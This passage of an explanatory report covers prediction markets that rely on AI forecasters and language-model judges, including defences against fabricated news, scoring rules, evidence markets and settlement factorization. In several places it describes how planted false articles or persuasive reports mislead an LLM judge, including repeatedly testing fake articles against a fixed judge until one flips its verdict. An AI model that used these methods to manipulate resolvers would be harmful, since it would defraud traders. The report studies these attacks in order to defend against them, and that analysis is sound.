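Zhang and Stadie tested the defences only on questions about share prices, so it is unclear how well they would work on prediction-market questions. A forecaster that searches the open web also can't divide the web into parts, because it doesn't control the search engine's index. Of these two defences, the AIA Forecaster and the Grok system could therefore add only the judge.

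### The cost when nobody attacks

Two of Lu and Zhang's defences did not reduce the forecaster's accuracy. The allow-list left its Brier score almost unchanged, at 0.248 compared with 0.250 (lower is better). Making one forecast per document improved the score to 0.222, because the forecaster had tended to give higher probabilities when it read more articles at once. The text-style filter removed 5% of genuine articles, a rate Lu and Zhang chose when they set its threshold.

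The judge had much greater drawbacks. It removed 99.7% of the false articles but also 34% of the genuine passages, including 47% of the fresh genuine articles that the researchers had added as a test. Its training data doesn't cover later events, so it often mistakes real news for invention. In 5% of cases it removed every passage, and the model had to forecast from the question alone. Only 37% of the forecasts that had been strong enough to act on remained so and pointed in the same direction.

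With the judge and the divided archive together, the system discarded 39% of the genuine passages and changed 29% of its decisions. Running the undefended system a second time changed 9% of decisions, so the defences account for about 20 percentage points of the change. The share of forecasts too weak to act on rose from 62% to 76%. A single forecast took 48 calls to the language model, 40 of them to judge passages, while the simplest forecaster needed one.

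Zhang and Stadie found no measurable loss of accuracy from these changes. This is only mildly reassuring, because short-term share prices are so hard to predict that a loss of a few points would be difficult to detect. Dividing the archive also reduced the response to a new, genuine article by about a third, and a trader loses money by reacting late to real news.

Whether a defence is worth its cost depends on how common attacks are. Suppose a share a of questions is under attack, the defence reduces the chance of a reversal on those questions by d, and each reversal costs L. The defence is worthwhile if adL exceeds its average cost per question. If 1% of questions are under attack and the defence reduces reversals from 20% to 11%, a reversal must cost more than 1,000 times as much as defending one question. A trader could therefore reserve the expensive checks for large orders, or for forecasts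 that depend on a newly published document.

### Proposals without a test

One promising but untested idea, from Zhang and Stadie, is to require corroboration from independent sources and count near-identical articles as one. An attacker would then need to control several sources instead of one. The rule would also exclude some genuine news, because often only one reporter has a story at first. Nobody has measured how much genuine news it would exclude.

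A milder version would give less weight to an event that appears in only one source. The AIA Forecaster's supervisor sometimes noticed this problem but had no rule for acting on it. Adding one would require no extra model calls, but it would have to be firm, since instructions to be skeptical didn't protect Lu and Zhang's cautious forecaster.

For systems that search the open web, Zhang and Stadie propose separating sources instead of passages. For example, each of ten agents could search a different set of publishers, so that no single publisher reached them all. They also suggest giving more weight to documents that have been in the index longer, since other people have had time to correct them. This would also slow the response to real news. Another option is a judge that can run its own searches before it decides whether an event happened.

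Lu and Zhang propose that a forecaster lower its confidence when its sources disagree, and that its owner compare its forecasts with market prices. The price comparison could reveal a large error in a forecast, but if it were used to check a resolver, it would have the same weakness as UMA's price check.

None of these four studies tested a program that resolves contracts. An attacker would need to deceive such a program only once to collect the payout.

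### Do strict rules exclude the truth?

Strict rules sometimes exclude accurate evidence, as they did with the trade journal's report on drug X. They also tend to favor official and well-known sources, even when those sources are slow, as in the US government shutdown, or disputed, as in Venezuela's election.

Automation also introduces bias. Chen and colleagues warn that a resolver might be fast but exclude evidence it can't process. An agent that can't open the regulator's website or read a scanned letter may rely on a news summary that is easier to read but less reliable.

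The objection is weak for a resolver, because traders can read the list of sources before they buy and price in a slow website or an untrustworthy government, unless the resolver decides afterward which sources to trust. But the contract's title should match its rules. If a contract pays on the electoral authority's announcement, its title should be "Whom will the authority declare the winner?" rather than "Who will win?"

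The objection is stronger for forecasters. A local newspaper may be the first to report a problem with the drug, and if a forecaster ignores that report until two news agencies confirm it, the forecaster will be late to update. It would do better to adjust its forecast in proportion to the report's credibility.

As another illustration, suppose there is a 5% chance that the regulator has found a serious safety problem. If it has, an obscure website has a 30% chance of reporting it first. If it hasn't, there is a 3% chance that such a report appears anyway. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a real problem after the report is

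(0.05 × 0.30) / (0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.03) ≈ 34%.

That justifies a further search and a moderate change in the forecast. If so much money is at stake that the chance of a false report rises to 10%, the same article raises the probability only to 14%. A forecaster should therefore be more skeptical of unverified news when somebody could profit from inventing it. How often people publish false reports is hard to estimate, because the experiments measured what happens after an attack, not how common attacks are.

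## Paying for honest evidence and separating the roles

Filters make deception harder but don't remove the motive for it. If a false article about drug X costs $100 to publish and gets past the checks 5% of the time, publishing it is worthwhile for anyone who would gain more than $2,000 when it gets through. Payment rules are meant to change the motive by making honest evidence pay better than false evidence. The published designs give people good reasons to disclose what they know, but most still need a judge that can tell good evidence from bad.

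### The logarithmic market scoring rule

Several of these designs build on the logarithmic market scoring rule, which Robin Hanson proposed in 2003. Under this rule, a program always offers to trade, so a buyer doesn't have to wait for a seller. If the program has sold y Yes contracts and n No contracts, its cost function is

C(y, n) = b ln(exp(y/b) + exp(n/b)).

A trader pays the difference between the function's value after the purchase and its value before. The price per share of a very small Yes purchase is exp(y/b) / (exp(y/b) + exp(n/b)), so it rises as people buy Yes, and the Yes and No prices always add to a dollar. A larger b makes the market more liquid, so the same purchase moves the price less.

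Suppose b is $100, a Yes contract on drug X's approval trades at 40 cents, and an agent puts the chance of approval at 50%. The agent can buy 40.5 Yes contracts for $18.23 before the price reaches 50 cents. If the regulator approves the drug, the agent makes $22.31. Otherwise it loses the $18.23. Both results equal b times the natural logarithm of a ratio, the new probability of the actual outcome divided by the old one. If the drug is approved, this is 100 × ln(0.5/0.4) = 22.31.

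The agent does best by moving the price exactly to its own estimate. It expects to make $2.04 if it stops at 50 cents, $1.54 if it stops at 45, and nothing if it pushes the price to 60. Stopping at its estimate is best only if the agent has no other stake in the price, such as shares in the drug company.

The operator's loss has a fixed limit. Each trader is paid for the change from the previous probability to the new one, so the intermediate steps cancel and only the first and last probabilities matter. If the price starts at 50 cents, the operator can lose at most b ln 2, or $69. For 10,000 such contracts, the worst case would be about $693,000. The operator takes on this possible loss so that traders have somebody to trade with in markets that attract few people.

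### Paying for evidence as well as forecasts

The scoring rule rewards an accurate probability but doesn't reveal the reasons for it. Suppose the starting estimate for drug X is 50% and two traders each say 70%. If they read the same article, the right combined estimate is 70%. If they have independent evidence of equal strength, it is 84%. The price alone can't distinguish these cases.

Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Markets*, propose a market in which traders can submit evidence, a forecast or both. The market changes Hanson's rule mainly by lowering b as the quality of the accumulated evidence rises. A trader's payment is the new b times the logarithm of their probability for the actual outcome, minus the old b times the logarithm of the previous trader's probability for that outcome.

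Logarithms of probabilities are negative, so a lower b makes the first term less negative and raises the payment. Suppose the forecast for drug X is 40%, and Ana submits a document that lowers b from $100 to $90 but leaves the forecast unchanged. She receives −10 × ln 0.4 = $9.16 if the regulator approves the drug and −10 × ln 0.6 = $5.11 if it doesn't, so she can't lose money, and she earns $6.73 on average. If the forecast had been 95%, the same document would have earned her only $1.99 on average, because evidence is worth less when the answer is nearly certain.

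The operator can still lose at most $69 if the market starts at 50%, so Ana's reward comes out of the same subsidy as everyone else's. The lower b leaves less for later forecasters to earn.

When an outside event settles the contract, as with drug X, Hossain and colleagues prove that traders expect to earn the most by submitting all their evidence and their true probability. The proof covers one trade at a time and includes only the payments from this market. It also assumes traders have enough money to move the price to their estimate. A trader with a limited budget, or one buying the same contract on Kalshi, could easily gain more than $6.73 by withholding a document for another day.

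In another version of the design, which uses a cost function, traders buy contracts instead of stating probabilities. Evidence lowers b, which pushes the price away from 50 cents even if nobody trades, and that may be the wrong direction. When b falls from $100 to $90, for example, a price of 40 cents drops to about 38.9 cents. If Ana's document favored approval, the price would still fall unless she also bought Yes. Kalshi and Polymarket use order books, and Hossain and colleagues leave open how to adapt the design to them.

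### The judge that decides what evidence is worth

The scheme depends on a measure of evidence quality. The proofs assume that somebody can calculate it, that it is never negative and that adding evidence never lowers it. In practice, irrelevant, false or duplicate material must also add nothing to the measure, or people will collect rewards for submitting it.

For contracts settled by an outside event, Hossain and colleagues suggest using a language model to measure the quality of a new document. The model gives a probability for the outcome before and after reading the document, and the quality score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, a standard measure of how much a probability distribution has changed. They expect a competent model to have enough knowledge of the world to ignore false documents.

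The experiments with fabricated news give little support for that expectation. A model's training data doesn't cover whether the regulator found a safety problem last week. In Zhang and Stadie's tests, false articles changed forecasts about three times as often as fresh genuine ones. An invented safety report that moved the judge from 60% to 20% would get a quality score of 0.335, about 65 times the 0.005 for a genuine report that moved the judge from 60% to 55%. If whoever invented the report later submitted a convincing correction that moved the judge back to 60%, the correction would earn credit too.

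Someone who submits a false document also loses nothing if the judge rejects it, because the basic design withholds the reward but imposes no penalty. Hossain and colleagues suggest a deposit as one remedy. They also assume that traders already have their evidence, whereas a real trader might have to spend days looking for it to earn a few dollars.

The design can also settle questions without an official answer, such as which of two language models is better at a task. Once traders have submitted a set number of documents, the market calculates the share that supports each answer. It then picks the winner by a lottery that favors the answer with more support. A temperature parameter sets how strongly the lottery favors that answer.

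This lottery limits what a trader can gain by withholding evidence. At a temperature of 1, a trader who holds 5% of the required documents can shift the chance of either answer by at most 2.5 percentage points, but an answer supported by every document then wins only 73% of the time. A temperature of 0.1 makes such an answer almost certain to win but raises the limit to 25 points. Honest disclosure is therefore only approximately optimal in this version, and bringing it closer to optimal makes the payouts more random.

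Hossain and colleagues reply that the person who asked the question can ignore the lottery and look at the documents. That works for comparing language models, where the collection of test questions is useful in itself, but traders in the drug X market would be unlikely to accept a lottery.

Because the evidence decides the payout in this version, the language model that judges it needs more protection. The model first accepts or rejects each document. Anyone who disagrees can then stake money and submit a counterargument, and the model decides again. Disputers who lose forfeit their stake. Since the same model decides both times, it may wrongly accept an article twice if the article exploits a flaw in its reasoning. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that the model remains a central point of failure.

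The study is theoretical, and nobody has shown how people or agents would behave in such a market. Two of its four authors work for Gensyn, a company that promotes the design in *Markets That Explain Themselves*.

### Paying people for agreeing with each other

Earlier designs compare people's reports instead of relying on a judge. In peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, the payment for a report depends on how it relates to other people's reports. A simple version pays a dollar for a match. Suppose Yes and No are equally likely and each reviewer is independently right 80% of the time. An honest reviewer then matches another honest reviewer 68% of the time, while one who reports the opposite of what they believe matches only 32%.

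Reviewers could do even better by all agreeing to say Yes, because their answers would always match. Language models' answers might match without any such agreement, because the models often make the same mistakes. More refined versions of peer prediction make collusion harder, but they generally assume that reviewers have no other interest in the answer.

Hossain and colleagues point out that reviewers who hold contracts would approve only the evidence that favors their side. Reviewers who plan to trade later would reject all evidence, because every accepted document reduces what they can still earn. The platform could outweigh these incentives by paying more for honest reviews, but it would have to charge higher trading fees to cover the payments.

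UMA also pays voters on disputed markets for agreeing with each other, but Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* gives two reasons why they might still choose the correct answer. The correct answer is the one voters would naturally expect others to choose, and because the losers' tokens go to the winners, an attacker who tries to buy the vote and fails loses money to honest voters. Both arguments are weaker when a few large holders can decide the result.

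The self-resolving market of Siddarth Srinivasan, Ezra Karger and Yiling Chen uses later forecasts in place of an official answer. As Hossain and colleagues describe it, people report one after another, and after each report there is a fixed chance that the market ends. If that chance were 10%, the market would collect ten reports on average. The market pays earlier participants according to how well they predicted the final report. Since nobody knows which report will be the last, and later participants have seen more, an earlier participant's best prediction is an honest estimate based on the evidence.

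Honest reporting is an equilibrium in this market, meaning it is the best strategy if everyone else is honest too. Hanson's rule gives a stronger guarantee, because under it honesty is the best strategy whatever the others do. A trader who could arrange to write the last report would also control everyone else's payment. For drug X, the official register is a better basis for payment, so self-resolving markets make more sense for questions that no institution will ever answer.

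### Keeping a report out of its own evaluation

Suppose an agent sends a report on drug X to a language model, which decides how the contract pays out, judges how helpful the report was and pays the agent. If the report misleads the model, it can distort the decision, and the agent can be rewarded for it.

Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, proposes a remedy called settlement factorization. A report may influence the public decision, since that is its purpose, but it must not influence the standard by which its author is paid. Applied to drug X, the process would have four steps:

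1. A program turns each report into a record of its claims and sources, leaving out persuasive language and instructions to the model.
2. The resolver decides the outcome and may use every record.
3. For each contributor, a separate evaluator judges the contribution against outside evidence, such as the restored register, a later audit or other people's reports. It doesn't see the contributor's own report.
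4. A program pays the contributor according to that evaluation and writes an explanation from the recorded decision, without making new findings.

Even with a separate prompt for each step, Ana can influence her own payment if the evaluator in the third step reads a summary based on her report. Two copies of the same model may also share a bias that she can exploit.

Della Penna calculates how much influence such a system can tolerate. Honest reporting remains the best choice if

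m > D + 2Lε,

where

- m is how much more an honest report earns than any dishonest one when the evaluation is free of influence and bias,
- D is the most the author could gain elsewhere by changing the decision,
- L is the gap between the highest and lowest possible payments, and
- ε is the most that influence or bias can change the probability of any evaluation result.

Suppose payments range from $0 to $100, honest reports earn at least $30 more than dishonest ones, and ε is 5%. The last term is then $10, so honesty is the best choice as long as the author could gain less than $20 elsewhere by lying. If Ana holds 1,000 Yes contracts and her report could turn a No into a Yes, she could gain $1,000. To guarantee her honesty under the formula, the platform would have to multiply all its payments by more than 50, raising the top payment above $5,000.

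If ε were 15%, the last term would be $30 and increasing the payments wouldn't help, because it would raise the reward for manipulation as fast as the reward for honesty. The platform would have to improve the evaluation instead, for example by replacing it with an independent one in a random sample of cases. If the author could gain $10 elsewhere, checking just over a third of the cases this way would be enough. The author must not be able to predict or influence which cases are checked.

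Paying everyone based on whether the group's decision was right would also give contributors little reason to be honest. In one of Della Penna's examples, people vote on a fact and are each right 80% of the time. With 21 voters, one vote decides the majority only about 0.2% of the time, so honesty adds at most 0.2 cents to a voter's expected payment when the maximum is a dollar. If the payment instead depends on whether the voter agrees with the majority of the other 20, honesty adds about 60 cents.

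That second rule again pays for agreement, and it fails if one person controls several of the 21 accounts. Della Penna acknowledges that separating the roles doesn't prevent collusion or fake identities, which are particularly hard to rule out on Polymarket, a pseudonymous blockchain market. Even an independent evaluator can be wrong. The paper proposes ways to measure ε but doesn't report a measurement for any real system.

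Evidence markets only partly meet Della Penna's requirement. The regulator decides whether drug X is approved, so Ana's document can't change the outcome. But the judge measures the document's quality by reading it, so the document still influences how much she earns.

### A simulated market with two ways of paying for evidence

Chen and colleagues argue for "HyperMarkets", in which learning agents perform core market functions such as providing liquidity and settling contracts. As part of their case, they tested payment rules in a simulation, after writing down their hypotheses. Each simulated world had up to 60 contracts on whether a dataset would be released within 12 days. A program called the monitor looked for relevant news, and a reviewer used what it found to settle the contracts.

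In one version, the market paid the monitor for every report it posted, so the monitor also posted repeats of old news. In the other, the market paid only for new, independent evidence. The researchers ran 40 worlds with simple programmed traders and six in which two Claude models read the news and supplied forecasts for their clients.

| Result per world | Paid per report | Paid for new evidence |
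|---|---|---|
| Contracts settled wrongly, 40 stylised worlds | 2.22 | 0.80 |
| Overall market score, 40 stylised worlds | 2.62 | 2.71 |
| Extra profit for Claude Sonnet's clients over Claude Haiku's, six worlds | 2.9 ± 3.9 | 12.5 ± 2.6 |

Paying per report led to more wrong settlements in 34 of the 40 worlds. Chen and colleagues say this result is largely built into the simulation, because they assumed that repeated reports use up the reviewer's time. The monitor could post duplicate reports but not invent evidence, so the experiment doesn't show whether the better payment rule would discourage fabricated news.

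The overall score rose by only 0.09. It adds up improvements in price accuracy and subtracts 0.5 for each wrong settlement. Avoiding 1.42 wrong settlements would have added 0.71 on its own, so the total improvement in price accuracy must have been about 0.6 smaller. A platform that looked only at settlement errors would have missed this.

With the Claude agents, paying for new evidence greatly increased the stronger model's advantage. Sonnet's clients earned more than Haiku's in all six worlds under this rule, while the difference under the other rule was too uncertain to show an advantage. A rule that improves the evidence can therefore widen the gap between people who can afford a better agent and those who can't. But the gap was small compared with the ordinary variation in people's profits, so few of Haiku's clients would have noticed it.

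It is unclear why the payment rule had this effect. The programmed version assumed that weaker agents mistake repeated news for new evidence. But the repeats barely changed either Claude model's accuracy, and Haiku's Brier score improved slightly, from 0.151 to 0.150. Chen and colleagues, who call the six worlds a pilot, mention the timing of the repeats and the way the agents traded as possible causes but didn't test them separately.

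One of their main predictions failed. They expected a market to gain more from planning its monitoring and review spending together as evidence became more useful for settlement, but the gain fell from 3.0 to −0.3. A reviewer who had prepared for cases without evidence still benefited when evidence arrived, so coordinating the two budgets added nothing. This is fairly good news for a platform because it suggests that the people who pay for evidence and those who review settlements don't have to plan together.

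### A judge fixed before trading

ForkLog reports that Andy Hall, the political scientist who built the Kalshi trading agent, wrote the proposal to lock in a language-model judge in advance. The proposal's publisher, a16z crypto, invests in blockchain companies and so has an interest in new uses for blockchains. Locking in the judge separates the roles in time, because nobody can choose a more convenient judge after seeing the evidence.

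Hall expects traders to allow for the judge's known habits. If the model tends to read "approval" strictly, for example, they will pay less for a Yes contract when a conditional approval looks likely. He accepts that somebody could try to corrupt the model's training data, but thinks this would be expensive and uncertain because it would have to happen long before the contract exists. He also expects that if every creator picks a different judge, traders will find it harder to compare contracts and their money will be spread over more markets. Common defaults would help, but they would make it more profitable to find a flaw in the default judge.

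Traders must also be able to check that the result came from the recorded judge. Bankless' *The Missing Layer in AI-Resolved Prediction Markets* argues that AI judges can work only if their decisions are reproducible. Otherwise, an operator could run the model several times and choose which answer to publish.

Neutrality doesn't guarantee accuracy. Gensyn's *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles* illustrates this with a potato, which is useless at reporting the weather but can't be influenced by traders' stakes or the market price. A language model can be far more accurate because it reads the evidence, but anyone who can publish evidence can try to influence the model.

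The strongest objection to a fixed judge is that a manipulator can privately test any number of false articles on it. If each article has a 5% chance of changing the verdict, 50 attempts have a 92% chance of producing at least one that works. The manipulator can wait for a successful test before buying contracts, so failed tests risk little money. The article must still get into the permitted sources, which is hard if the rules require several established publishers to report the event independently.

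Traders can profit from an evaluator's predictable mistakes even without false evidence. In Della Penna's analysis, people can exploit a biased evaluator by telling it what it tends to accept. A trader who studies the evaluator might use that knowledge honestly, to avoid an ambiguous contract, or dishonestly, to word a misleading report.

A platform could reduce this advantage by fixing the rules and a list of AI judges before trading, then drawing one judge at random after the deadline for evidence. An article that fools three of ten judges would then succeed only 30% of the time. The draw must be public and outside the platform's control, just as contributors must not be able to predict Della Penna's audits. A random draw would work best against tricks that exploit one model's quirks, and less well against ordinary false news, which can mislead many models at once.
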